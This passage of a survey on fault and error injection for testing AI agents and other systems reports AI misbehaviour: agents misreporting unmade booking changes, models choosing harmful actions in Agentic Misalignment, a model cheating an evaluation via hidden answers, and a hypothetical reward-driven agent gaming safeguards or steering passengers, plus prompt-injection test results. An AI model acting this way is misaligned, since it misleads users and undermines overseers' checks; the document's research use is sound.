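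Jha and colleagues compare their scenarios with a fatal Tesla crash in which the car ahead changed lanes and the Autopilot software accelerated towards another vehicle that it recognised too late. Investigators attributed the crash to a design problem, but a hardware fault that delayed recognition could have had the same result. Injecting such a delay would show that the car has no safety margin in that scene, but not that the undamaged software is slow to recognise vehicles there.

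### Agents with a damaged weight

A driving system overwrites a momentary error when it next recalculates, but a damaged weight in memory affects every token a language model produces. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, by Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, examines how flipping two bits in one random weight affects agents over entire tasks.

The experimenters used 218 tasks from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, a model turns instructions into commands for household devices. AgentDojo gives an agent a user's task and the tools to do it, and plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Agentic Misalignment puts an agent in scenarios where it could choose to do something harmful. They ran each task 8 to 13 times without damage and 15 to 25 times with it, for 6,814 runs in all. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, and they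 also tested Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B.

AgentDojo was the only benchmark that gave an agent several turns, so recovery could be observed only there. Some damaged models repeated a single token until they reached the limit, which the experimenters call a token storm. This happened in 11.3% of runs with Qwen3.6, 4.8% with Granite and 1.3% with Qwen3.8. No agent recovered from a token storm, because the benchmark ends a run that makes no progress. Agents recovered from some malformed tool calls, which are requests to other software that do not follow the required format. Some noticed that the change they wanted had not happened and tried again, while others compared their request with the tool's description and corrected it. Qwen3.6 completed the user's task after 24.4% of malformed calls, Qwen3.8 after 25.9% and Granite after 3.3%.

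The paper is less clear about how often the faults caused malformed calls. It reports 11.0% for Qwen3.6, 61.4% for Qwen3.8 and 2.3% for Granite, but describes these figures as shares of runs in one place and shares of tool calls in another. The Qwen3.8 figure cannot be a share of runs. If 61.4% of its runs had contained a malformed call and only 25.9% of those had succeeded, at most 54.5% of all runs could have succeeded, but the paper reports 57.0%. The paper also gives no rate for undamaged models, so Qwen3.8 may make some of these malformed calls even without faults.

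The faults lengthened Qwen3.6's output more than they reduced its accuracy. On HomeBench, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while the average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 tokens per run to 2,505. Output grew by 31.7% on Agentic Misalignment and by 5.6% on AgentDojo, where the benchmark cut many token storms short. Across all three benchmarks, output grew by 38.0%, and runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the extra tokens. A limit on repeated tokens would presumably prevent most of this growth.

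Other faults are harder to notice because the model still writes fluently and issues valid commands. Examples of the resulting errors include misreading a number, changing a transaction without justification and sending a report to the wrong person. These outputs have the same form as ordinary mistakes. Qwen3.6 got 28.6% of HomeBench answers wrong with a fault and 24.4% without one, so the undamaged model made about 85% as many errors.

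### Harmful actions with and without the fault

The Agentic Misalignment results show the same pattern more sharply. The benchmark measures harm with a count of harmful actions and with an automatic classifier.

| Model | Harmful actions, undamaged | Harmful actions, damaged | Classifier verdict, undamaged | Classifier verdict, damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% | 38.9% | 46.7% |
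| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

Qwen3.6 acted harmfully in a third of its undamaged runs, so someone who saw only the damaged runs might blame too much of its harmful behavior on the flipped bits. Even if the fault caused the entire increase, it would account for 8.9 of the 42.2 percentage points in the damaged runs, or about a fifth. The other two models acted harmfully slightly less often with damage than without it. Replacing Qwen3.6 with either of them would have lowered the rate by about 28 points, far more than repairing the memory would have.

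The rates for the undamaged models show that most of the harmful behaviour was present in the trained weights before anyone injected a fault. They do not show why the models acted harmfully, and they reveal little about ordinary use because the scenarios are designed to give the models the opportunity to do harm.

The faults may not have made Qwen3.6 more harmful. Rubey and colleagues write that more rigorous statistics are needed to separate the effects of faults from the ordinary variation between runs, and they give no confidence intervals. Their percentages fit about 90 damaged runs per model. If there were also 90 undamaged runs, the 8.9-point increase would have a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily have produced it. On AgentDojo, Qwen3.8 completed 51.0% of users' tasks when undamaged and 57.0% when damaged. A random flip is unlikely to improve a model that much,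 which suggests that differences of this size can come from chance.

The damage also did not change average vulnerability to prompt injection much. Among pairs of runs in which both the damaged and the undamaged agent did the user's task correctly and received the attacker's instructions, the two agents' attack success rates differed by at most 1.6 points for each of the three models.

One fault was much more serious than the average. The experimenters took a flip that had led to a successful attack on Qwen3.6, reproduced it in the model, and ran the model on all the AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded 43.0% of the time, up from 31.0%, while success on users' tasks went from 56.0% to 58.0%. On the tasks set in the messaging program Slack, attack success rose from 57.0% to 92.0%. Because the experimenters chose this flip for the attack it had allowed, the result doesn't show how common such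 flips are. But it shows that two wrong bits can weaken a model's resistance to attack without lowering its success on users' tasks, the score its operators are most likely to watch.

### Broken parts in production

Real hardware faults are frequent enough to matter to companies that train large models. These companies worry particularly about silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that ByteDance used during 35 million hours of training on GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure in training, and in the other 15, training continued with wrong numbers.

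The detector relies partly on an old check for matrix multiplication, which compares the row sums of AB with A times the row sums of B. The two should be equal, but rounding in 16-bit arithmetic makes them differ slightly, and that difference can hide a real error. Lei's group ran a classical coverage experiment, which improved the detector, by injecting errors of known sizes to find out how small an error the check could catch. With the sums kept in 32 bits, the check caught nearly every error as large as the usual rounding difference. With 16-bit sums, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be caught about as reliably.

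On eight machines that had already produced silent errors, the detector found all eight faults and the chip vendor's own diagnostic tests found two. The comparison favours the new detector, because most machines that the vendor's tests could catch had been removed before training began. Still, a chip can pass the standard tests and then corrupt a model. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance, and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of faulty devices. About a quarter of the faults appeared before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared around a year afterwards, which the vendor's analysis attributes to wear. When tests miss a faulty chip, engineers who see training go wrong may spend weeks looking for a bug in correct software, which is the reverse of the mistake that the argument about learned functions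 warns against.

Broken parts also affect models already in use. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its Claude models gave worse answers to some users in August and early September of that year. The cause was three bugs in the systems that run the models, not a change to the models' weights. The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The second, a misconfiguration of some servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so a user who wrote in English might see a Thai word in the answer. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for chips, and it sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration.

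These were systematic software faults, but they had the same effect as a broken chip: users did not get the output that the trained model should have produced. Users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic says its evaluations missed it partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a fault may not show up in benchmark scores. A company could check its evaluations by fault injection, for example by dropping the most probable token once in a thousand steps and seeing whether any score changes enough to be noticed.

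### The four questions

Hardware faults are easy to describe with a fault model. In the agent experiment, the type is two inverted bits, the place is one weight, the time is before the run and the duration is the whole run. If each of the 27 billion weights in Qwen3.6 is 16 bits, there are 120 pairs of bits per weight and about 3.2 trillion possible faults, which anyone can sample at random. One pair in eight includes the top bit of the exponent, which may be why so much of the damage occurred in a few runs.

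Whether the injected faults resemble real ones is less certain. Rubey and colleagues flip two bits because the error-correcting codes in modern GPUs repair single flips. But the common codes that Jha and colleagues assume also detect two flips in the same stretch of memory, and a machine that detects an error it cannot repair would normally stop instead of running on with the damage. For a similar reason, *ReaLM* (2025) injects errors into calculations but not memory. Real defects have not matched either assumption perfectly. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to memory in which a single bit had flipped without triggering the error correction, although most of the faults they found were in arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues found no memory faults among their cases.

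Real defects also differ from injected flips in their timing. Most tools inject an error once or leave one wrong value in place, whereas all the defects that Lei's group confirmed kept recurring irregularly on the same chips. Many appeared only for certain input values. One defective GPU produced a wrong training result in only one of 50 identical runs. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, imitate this pattern more closely by injecting intermittent errors into matrix multiplications during training. Some of these errors resembled harmless rounding noise, and others made training diverge. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, avoid the problem by comparing training on healthy machines with training on machines that have real defects.

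Testers can easily tell a right response from a wrong one when the undamaged model is a good enough standard. Huang and colleagues make their models always choose the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer and any difference must come from the injected flip. Agents that choose tokens partly at random can respond differently in two undamaged runs, so testers need many runs with and without the fault. The undamaged model can also be a bad standard. If testers judged Qwen3.6 only by comparison with its undamaged version, a damaged run that repeated one of the undamaged model's harmful actions would count as a correctly handled fault. Agentic Misalignment avoids this problem only because its designers decided in advance which actions are harmful.

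The results also do not depend entirely on ordinary performance. Without damage, Qwen3.6 completed 56.0% of users' tasks on AgentDojo and Qwen3.8 completed 51.0%, so an operator might consider them about equally good. With two bits flipped in one weight, token storms were nearly nine times as common in Qwen3.6 as in Qwen3.8. An operator worried about faulty memory therefore has a reason to prefer Qwen3.8 despite its lower score without damage.

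## Wrong tool results and wrong model outputs as injected errors

A tester who flips a bit in a model's weights knows what broke but cannot predict which wrong answers will follow. Error injection starts with the wrong answer and leaves its cause open, as in the imagined test that sent the airline an unrequested flight change. In a system built around a trained model, testers can corrupt something the model reads, such as the reply from a flight search, to see how the model copes. They can also replace the model's output with a wrong one to see how the rest of the system copes.

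### Leaving the cause open

The brake controller may read 130 km/h from a wheel turning at 2 km/h because of a stuck memory cell, a cracked sensor or a programming mistake. A tester can check whether the controller handles this wrong reading by injecting it, without reproducing its cause.

*Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) proposes judging injected faults by the errors they produce. Comparing them with real faults would be more convincing, but it is hard to collect enough records of what real faults did. If two techniques produce the same errors, testers can use the more convenient one. Writing wrong values with software is usually more convenient, because testers can aim it precisely, repeat it exactly and need no radiation source.

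The group tested this idea on MARS, a prototype fault-tolerant computer from Vienna that was running a program to keep a ball rolling on a tilting plane. They bombarded chips with heavy ions, forced values onto pins, applied electromagnetic interference, and flipped bits in the stored program or its data. They recorded which of the computer's built-in checks detected each error. Flipped bits in the program set off the hardware checks about as often as the physical methods did, but flipped bits in the data set them off less often. The last checks, which compare repeated calculations and message checksums, caught more than 95% of the errors from altered data and less than 4% of those from any physical method. Someone who had altered only data might have wrongly concluded that the hardware checks were useless, because the errors had bypassed them.

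Christmansson, Hiller and Rimén (1998), in *An Experimental Comparison of Fault and Error Injection*, compared injected errors with programming mistakes. They tested a computer that stops a landing fighter plane with a cable across the runway. They put 200 mistakes into its source code, one at a time, and ran each with eight combinations of aircraft and speed. They ran the same eight cases with 675 injected errors, such as flipped bits in memory and delays to the processor.

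Generating all 675 errors took two and a half minutes, while preparing a single programming mistake took nearly two minutes of work. The error runs were also four times as fast as the runs with mistakes, mainly because the experimenters loaded the modified program afresh for every run with a mistake. If they had loaded each program once for all eight cases, the error runs would have been only 1.3 times as fast.

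The group also measured how strongly the kind of failure, such as running off the runway or stopping in the wrong place, depended on what they injected. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1, the type of error scored 0.85 and the type of programming mistake 0.28. The choice of wrong values therefore largely determines which failures a campaign finds. Christmansson and his co-authors regard errors injected at set times as the least accurate imitation of programming mistakes, and recommend them as a low-effort option where low realism is acceptable. Their target system had no mechanisms for handling faults, so the comparison does not show whether the two methods would give the same coverage.

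### Wrapping an agent's tools

Testers inject errors into the tools an agent calls by putting a small program, called a wrapper, between the agent and each tool. The wrapper returns the tool's real reply to most calls and an error message or altered data to the rest.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a wrapper that triggers a fault in 20% of calls and draws the fault type from a fixed distribution.

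| Type of fault | Share of faults | What the wrapper simulates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | 30% | The request takes too long |
| Error response | 25% | The server reports an internal error |
| Rate limit | 20% | The server refuses because it has received too many requests |
| Network error | 15% | The connection fails |
| Partial failure | 5% | The reply is incomplete or cut off |
| Invalid response | 3% | The reply is malformed |
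| Empty response | 2% | The reply contains nothing |

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench simulates customer service, from which the group used 26 airline tasks with verified answers. The score for fault robustness is

R = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1).

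Most models scored close to 1. They differed much more when the instructions were reworded but kept the same meaning. The paper concludes that models handle technical failures gracefully but remain sensitive to wording.

Some of the success may be due to the wrapper. In the paper's pseudocode, the wrapper tries up to three times to recover from a triggered fault, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The fault reaches the agent only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. If the experiments ran this way, only about 2.1% of calls returned a fault to the agent, although faults were triggered in 20%. An agent that made ten calls would have had a 19% chance of meeting at least one fault, compared with 89% if every triggered fault had reached it.

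*ReliabilityBench* has a simpler wrapper, which returns either an error message or an altered reply, with no hidden recovery. It compares types of fault on 20 tasks, and the wider study uses two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Agents completed 98.75% of runs with only timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete replies, 96.25% with a mixture of faults and 93.75% with rate limits. The paper ranks rate limits as the most damaging fault, but each percentage comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst conditions differ by only four successes (79 against 75), which could easily be chance. Rewording the tasks lowered Gemini's score from 96.9% to 88.1%, and the paper reports a fall to 84.0% when rewording and faults were combined.

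### Errors without an error message

Nine-tenths of the faults in the table above give a clear sign of failure. An agent that receives "connection refused" can try again or tell the user that it has no answer. A normal-looking reply that contains a false value gives the agent no such warning.

*AgentCheck* first runs the agent with working tools and records every reply. It then reruns the agent from the recording with one reply altered and the others unchanged, which allows a direct comparison, and marks where the two runs diverge. If the agent then makes a call that is not in the recording, the call goes to the real tool. A developer can add a safeguard and run the agent a third time against the same fault.

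The suite has 120 scenarios, ten for each of its twelve types of fault, and uses fixed rules to decide whether the agent passes. The five configurations of agent and model tested each passed between 77 and 105 scenarios. On average, they passed 92% of the scenarios with timeouts, error messages, refused permissions or changed formats, but only about 48% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, a user asks for the most recent figure for India's population, and the altered reply gives the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with its year. Three of the five configurations presented it as current. The other two detected the old date and gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

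Automatic retries, the standard remedy, worked only for faults that produce a visible error, such as timeouts. A retry does not help with stale data when the second reply is as old as the first. With Llama, the weakest model, retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but the pass rate for stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 whatever the developers added.

This makes the overall score depend heavily on the mix of faults. An agent with the average pass rates would score about 88% on a suite with nine announced faults for every silent one, and about 52% with the proportions reversed. Coverage also depends on the mix in Arlat and Moraes's example, where three modules receive equal numbers of faults in the test but not in service. The *AgentCheck* team wrote the scenarios with silent data faults itself and describes its findings about them as a hypothesis.

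### What the agent had seen

Two agents that rely on the same false value may fail in different ways. Suppose two booking agents each ask a reservation system to change a flight, and the system replies "success" without changing anything. One agent tells the passenger that the change is done. The other reads the booking again, sees the old flight, and still tells the passenger that the change is done. An ordinary fault injection score counts both runs as the same failure, although only the second agent had evidence against what it said.

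He, Dong and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *SSCBench*. They ran agents on the shop and airline tasks in τ-bench with four kinds of false information: a return flight dated too early, the wrong type of payment, the wrong option for an ordered item, and a confirmation of a booking change that never happened. The 1,191 runs used five models: two from DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Claude Sonnet 5. A model attempted a task with a fault only if it had first completed that task without one.

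For each kind of false information, the group defined what counted as evidence against it. The evidence had to come from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, concern the same booking or item, and be enough to contradict the false value given only what the agent could see. The group included a case only if the agent could have obtained this evidence through ordinary tool calls before first using the value. They then checked in each run whether the agent had obtained it before then.

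The false confirmation gave the clearest results. The agent relied on it in 101 of the 141 runs in the main analysis. In 44 of those 101 runs, the agent saw the unchanged booking at some point, but in only 17 did it see the booking before first using the false information. The following breakdown combines these counts with the shares that He and colleagues give for each model.

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the confirmation |
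| --- | --- | --- |
| Before first using the information | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

Agents relied on the false confirmation in 72% of runs (101 of 141). They did so in only 30% of runs (17 of 57) when the evidence arrived in time, but in all 84 runs when it did not. The overall rate therefore mostly measures how often agents check their work, rather than how often they accept false information when they could know better. A developer might prevent many of those 84 failures by making the software read every booking again after a change, but an agent that has read the booking and still misreports it needs a different remedy.

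Even the 30% combines models that behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Luna looked at the booking in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the confirmation in one. The other models looked in time in 28 runs and relied on the confirmation in 16 of them. He et al. warn that such comparisons are descriptive, because the agents themselves determine what they see, and a model that checks more may also reason better.

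The score also depends on the interface. When the group removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115. A company that tested its agent with one version of its booking software could get a very different result after a small redesign.

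In the test with false return dates, the agents had enough information to detect the error. The same reply gave the date of the outward flight, which was later than the return date. The agents still relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

### What tool faults leave untested

A tool fault can expose failures of an intact model, which the strict form of the argument about learned functions does not account for. If a tool returns an old census and the agent presents it as current, the agent has a weakness even though no chip or program has broken. In the language of the car standards, the stale reply is a triggering condition, and the model's tendency to accept it is a performance insufficiency.

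But injecting bad tool replies exposes only the failures that those replies trigger. The booking agent that treats "What would it cost to fly on Tuesday?" as an order can make that mistake when every tool works. Rabanser and colleagues' formula removes such mistakes from the score. An agent that completes half of its tasks whether or not faults are injected gets a perfect score of 1. This is reasonable for a measure meant to separate robustness from competence, and the paper also reports accuracy. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as a measure of safety.

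Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with the user's intent. They also leave out adversarial attacks and use "safety" narrowly, to mean limits on how severe an agent's operational failures are.

### Replacing the model's output

Testers who want to know what happens after a model makes a mistake can supply the mistake themselves. Makers of automated cars do this with perception error models. A driving simulator records the position of every simulated pedestrian, but producing camera images realistic enough to test a neural network is difficult. A perception error model replaces both the camera and the network. It takes the true list of objects and returns one with some objects missing or slightly out of position, and the car's planning software then uses that list to drive.

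Andrea Piazzoni and colleagues proposed this kind of test in 2020, because the usual accuracy scores for perception do not show whether a car can drive safely with the errors that remain. In *PEM* (2023), Piazzoni's group fitted the errors to recorded driving data and compared cameras, laser scanners and a combination of the two. Craig Innes and Subramanian Ramamoorthy used a perception error model in 2022 to estimate how often an automatic braking system would fail when failures are rare. They used importance sampling, which makes dangerous errors more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate to account for the change. If a dangerous run of missed detections occurs in one approach in 10,000, the simulator can produce it in one in ten, and the testers count each resulting collision as a thousandth.

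The result can be no better than the model of the errors. For the boar on the road, the car had 40 images in which to detect the obstacle before it had to brake. Suppose a network misses an obstacle in a share m of all images, and that after one miss the next image is also a miss with probability s. The chance of missing the obstacle in n images in a row is then

P = m × s^(n − 1).

With m = 5% and independent misses, s is also 5%, and the chance of missing the boar in all 40 images is about 10⁻⁵². If s is 95%, the chance is 0.7%, or about one approach in 150. If the network misses some obstacles completely and never misses the others, s is 1 and the chance is 5%. All three networks miss 5% of images, so a perception error model that reproduces only the average would represent them identically.

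Testers can estimate s from labelled recordings, along with the effects of distance, darkness and partly hidden objects. But the resulting error model covers only the kinds of object and scene in those recordings. If neither the training photographs nor the recordings include boars, the error model will not simulate failures to detect boars. Importance sampling cannot correct this, because it only changes how often known errors occur.

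Testers can do something similar with agents by altering the language model's replies before the surrounding software receives them. *SSCBench* mentions AgentChaos, a tool that injects faults at this point and traces how they spread through the agent's work. For example, a tester might put a wrong flight number in a correctly formatted command to see whether any later step checks it against the passenger's request.

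### The model as an unreliable component

Engineers can also design for wrong outputs without predicting them. They assume that the model may produce any output its format allows, and put the protection in parts whose behaviour they can check. Rabanser and colleagues describe one version as a "verified wrapper", a small program that checks the agent's actions against a rule, for example that it must never delete files outside its working directory. Nobody needs to verify the language model itself for such a rule to hold.

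*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests software that carries out an agent's actions. Xu recorded 96 responses from language models and replayed the same responses through several versions of the software. No model ran during the tests, so differences between versions came from the software. In one group of tests, the actions lacked valid authorisation. Versions that refuse such actions blocked all 100, and a version that lets them through carried out all 100.

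In another group of tests, the software crashed or received the same request twice. The full version never repeated an action in 200 such tests, while each of the simpler versions did so in 117. The protection slowed the full version to about one-seventh the speed of the least protected one. Xu did not replace the recorded responses with wrong ones, so the experiment shows how to isolate the surrounding software, but not how well that software would handle a model's mistakes.

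Output replacement is easiest to use for testing a strict rule, because the tester does not need to know how often the model makes each mistake. If the reservation system must refuse any change that the passenger has not confirmed, the tester can send thousands of arbitrary unconfirmed changes, and the rule does not hold if the system accepts even one. But such rules cover only part of what can go wrong. An agent can obey a rule about which files it may edit and still write a false sentence into one of them.

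Adding more models protects less well. Rabanser and colleagues point out that language models often share training data and fail in correlated ways, so a majority vote may repeat a shared mistake. Testers who corrupted each model's output independently would overestimate the protection, as with the two pedestrian recognisers.

### Errors with a purpose

Random errors are a particularly poor imitation of a model that pursues a wrong goal. In the imagined test of the booking agent, the safeguards reversed 380 of 400 unwanted changes, a coverage of 0.95. If an agent makes unwanted changes by accident and the injected changes resemble its mistakes, the safeguards would fail to reverse about one in 20.

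Suppose training has rewarded the agent for the number of flights it changes, and the agent can see which changes survive. If it tries 20 kinds of change, each with an independent 5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one does, the agent can use that kind every time. The safeguards' coverage for this agent could then drop from 0.95 to near zero, even though the safeguards have not changed. Trial and error is enough for this to happen, without any intent to deceive.

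In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by finding an expected answer in hidden source code. A tester who corrupted the model's submissions at random would almost never produce the one answer that the scoring program accepts, so the scoring would appear sound.

Testers can respond by choosing wrong outputs as an opponent would, studying the safeguards and injecting the change most likely to get past them. This finds gaps that random errors would probably miss, but it no longer estimates a probability, because the testers did not draw the changes from any population. If they find no gap, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill and how long they tried. Strict rules also protect less well against a purposeful agent than they seem to. If the reservation system accepts only changes that the passenger has confirmed, an agent rewarded for changes may learn to write messages that lead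 passengers to confirm them.

### Which errors, and how often?

Fault models are more complete for tool replies than for model outputs. In *AgentCheck*, the user specifies the type of fault, the tool and the call number, and *SSCBench* also fixes how long the fault lasts. A tester can specify the same details for a model's output if it is a list of objects or a command with a few fields. Free text is harder because there are practically unlimited possible wrong replies, and few of them resemble what a model would write.

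A company can check whether the injected tool faults resemble those in service. Rabanser and colleagues give no measurements for the percentages in the table of seven faults, but timeouts and refused requests leave records, so the company can replace those percentages with its own. Silent errors leave fewer traces, and the agents in *AgentCheck* handled them worst. To compare injected model mistakes with real ones, the company needs labelled examples of the model's failures, which again cover only the situations that someone thought to label.

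In either kind of test, the results can be easy to judge if the outcome is a state that a program can check, such as a collision in the simulator or the final contents of a booking database. It is harder to judge what an agent relied on. Three people independently reviewed 120 of the *SSCBench* runs, and a fourth settled their disagreements. He and colleagues also gave this job to a language model, along with a description of the fault. The model judged 20 runs in which the agent had avoided the false value, and in 16 of them it wrongly concluded that the agent had relied on that value.

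Both kinds of test can reveal differences that don't appear in ordinary tests. When the tools worked, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 29 of the 30 booking-change tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 30. When the tool falsely confirmed the change, Luna relied on the confirmation in 1 of 29 runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in all 30. The three imagined networks that each miss 5% of images would look equally good when tested on single photographs, but a simulator with a suitable error model would show that one of them hits an obstacle in one of every twenty approaches.

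## Defects deliberately put into a model

Replacing a model's output with a wrong one tests the system around the model but not the model itself. To find out whether tests or investigators would detect a bad habit or a bad goal in a model, researchers have to put one there by training or editing the model.

Engineers had faced the same problem with ordinary software. Programs do not wear out, so to test whether a system tolerates a bug, an engineer has to add one, and it should resemble the bugs programmers introduce by accident.

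### Bugs collected from released programs

In 2006, João Durães and Henrique Madeira published a fault model based on bugs that had already reached users. *Field Studies on Resilience*, by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, summarises the method. Durães and Madeira took 12 open-source programs, among them the text editor Vim, the Linux kernel and a strategy game, and collected the patches that corrected each program after its release. They identified 668 bugs by comparing the code before and after each correction.

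They sorted the bugs by what the programmer had done. In 64.2% the programmer had left something out, in 33.1% had written something wrong, and in 2.7% had added something unnecessary. They then divided these groups into types precise enough for a tool to reproduce. The most common type, at about 10%, was a missing "if" statement together with the instructions it controls. In the brake controller, the missing code might tell it to ignore a wheel speed that changes impossibly fast. Twelve types accounted for 50.69% of all the bugs.

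The proportions resembled those in an earlier study of large database and operating-system programs. For instance, mistakes in the steps of a procedure made up 40.1% of the newer collection and 43.4% of the older one, while missing or wrong checks made up 25.0% and 17.5%. Duraes and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the mix does not depend much on the kind of program. If they are right, engineers can inject a realistic mix of bugs into a program that has no bug records of its own. However, the mix shows only that missing checks are more common than superfluous ones, for example, and not how many of either remain in a particular program.

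The researchers also needed a standard of correctness to identify bugs, so they assumed that every program's requirements and specification were right. Their collection would therefore exclude the brake controller that meets its specification on gravel but stops too late. This fault model is based on better evidence than most, but by definition it excludes the failures that the argument about learned functions addresses.

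### Bugs that tests would have caught

Planted bugs can be unrealistic even if their types are realistic. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, planted bugs of common types in two database programs, MySQL and PostgreSQL, and in RTEMS, a small operating system for embedded computers. He made 76,416 versions with one bug each and ran each version through 50 of the developers' own tests, for a total of 3.8 million runs.

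Natella reasoned that developers would have found and fixed any bug that makes most of their tests fail, so such a bug cannot resemble those that remain after release. By this criterion, 14.57% of the bugs planted in MySQL were unrepresentative, as were 23.13% in PostgreSQL and 72.23% in RTEMS. The RTEMS figure is probably high because its tests are thorough, executing 96% of its code. Natella set the threshold at half the tests, but a different threshold would have given similar results, because most bugs made either fewer than a fifth or more than nine-tenths of the tests fail.

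Obvious bugs can distort a coverage figure. Suppose an operating system restarts any task that crashes, and this rescues it from 95% of obvious bugs but only 60% of those that hide from tests. If 72% of the injected bugs are obvious, measured coverage is

0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.85.

Since testing removes most of the obvious bugs before release, coverage in service would be closer to 0.60.

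Natella also compared the bugs that stayed hidden with those that did not. The two groups contained much the same mix of types but sat in different files and functions, so whether a bug stayed hidden depended on its location rather than on the types Durães and Madeira had researched so carefully. Natella used measures such as a function's length and its number of connections to other functions to predict where bugs would stay hidden, which let him drop up to 69% of the planted bugs. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2012), the journal article on these experiments, describes such filtering as essential for meaningful results.

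As a check, he took 9,280 of the best-hidden bugs in MySQL and ran each faulty version for half an hour under a heavy load of simulated business transactions. Only 2.44% caused a failure, so these bugs were hard to find. However, the criterion shows only that a planted bug could survive testing. A programmer might never have made that mistake, so Popov and Strigini's doubt about injected programming mistakes still applies.

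### Mutation testing of neural networks

Mutation testing plants bugs in the same way. As Natella explains, fault injection checks whether a running system survives a bug, while mutation testing checks whether the tests detect it. Each altered copy of the program is a mutant, and the tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result from the original program. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed. It has the same form as coverage, with the test suite in place of the protective mechanism.

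*DeepMutation* (2018) put defects into neural networks that recognise handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Its tools could alter the training data, the training program or the finished network. Altering the finished network takes less computing because it needs no retraining, but it resembles random damage to weights more than a developer's mistake.

DeepCrime, a tool that Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues published in 2021, followed Durães and Madeira's approach and based its mutations on mistakes developers had made. The group looked for these in bug reports, programmers' questions to one another and interviews with experts. According to *DeepMetis* (2021), which used the tool to improve test sets, the group proposed 35 kinds of mutation and implemented 24. The mistakes include wrong labels, missing training data and an unsuitable learning rate (how far each training step changes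 the weights). The overall mutation score is the average over all kinds, so a rare mistake counts as much as a common one.

In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared mutants with real faults. They started from collections of faulty training programs and data that had corrected versions. They made mutants from each corrected version, some by altering what went into training and others by altering the trained network. Because training involves chance, they trained each version several times and estimated how likely each test input was to expose the fault or mutation.

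The study used two measures, coupling strength and similarity. Suppose 100 test images expose a mutant, 50 expose the real fault, and 40 expose both. Leaving out the probabilities, the coupling strength is the share of mutant-exposing images that also expose the real fault, 40/100 = 0.40. The similarity is the number of images that expose both divided by the number that expose either, 40/110 = 0.36. If only 20 images exposed a second mutant, and all of them also exposed the real fault, its coupling strength would be 1 and its similarity 20/50 = 0.40. Any test set that kills the second mutant therefore also detects the real fault, even though the two behave quite differently.

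Mutants made before training scored significantly higher on both measures than mutants made afterwards. But mutating a trained network is much faster, taking about 1/150 of the time by one estimate that Ahmed and colleagues cite. The faster method is therefore the less realistic one, as it was when Christmansson's group compared injected errors with programming mistakes.

### How real are the real faults?

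The comparison depends on the quality of its collections of real faults, and Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, found serious problems in such collections. They examined 490 faults from five collections and judged 305 suitable for study. For each of these, they checked whether the faulty code and the correction matched the original report, whether the training data were those the report described, and whether those data were realistic. Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all the conditions. They then relaxed the data conditions for one class of bug, which gave them 90 faults to try to reproduce, and they reproduced 49.

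Three of the four collections that Ahmed and colleagues used are among those five. The group kept only faults that ran and visibly changed the network's behaviour, which removes some of the problem. But a mutant that closely resembles a "real" fault in such a collection may instead resemble someone's reconstruction of that fault.

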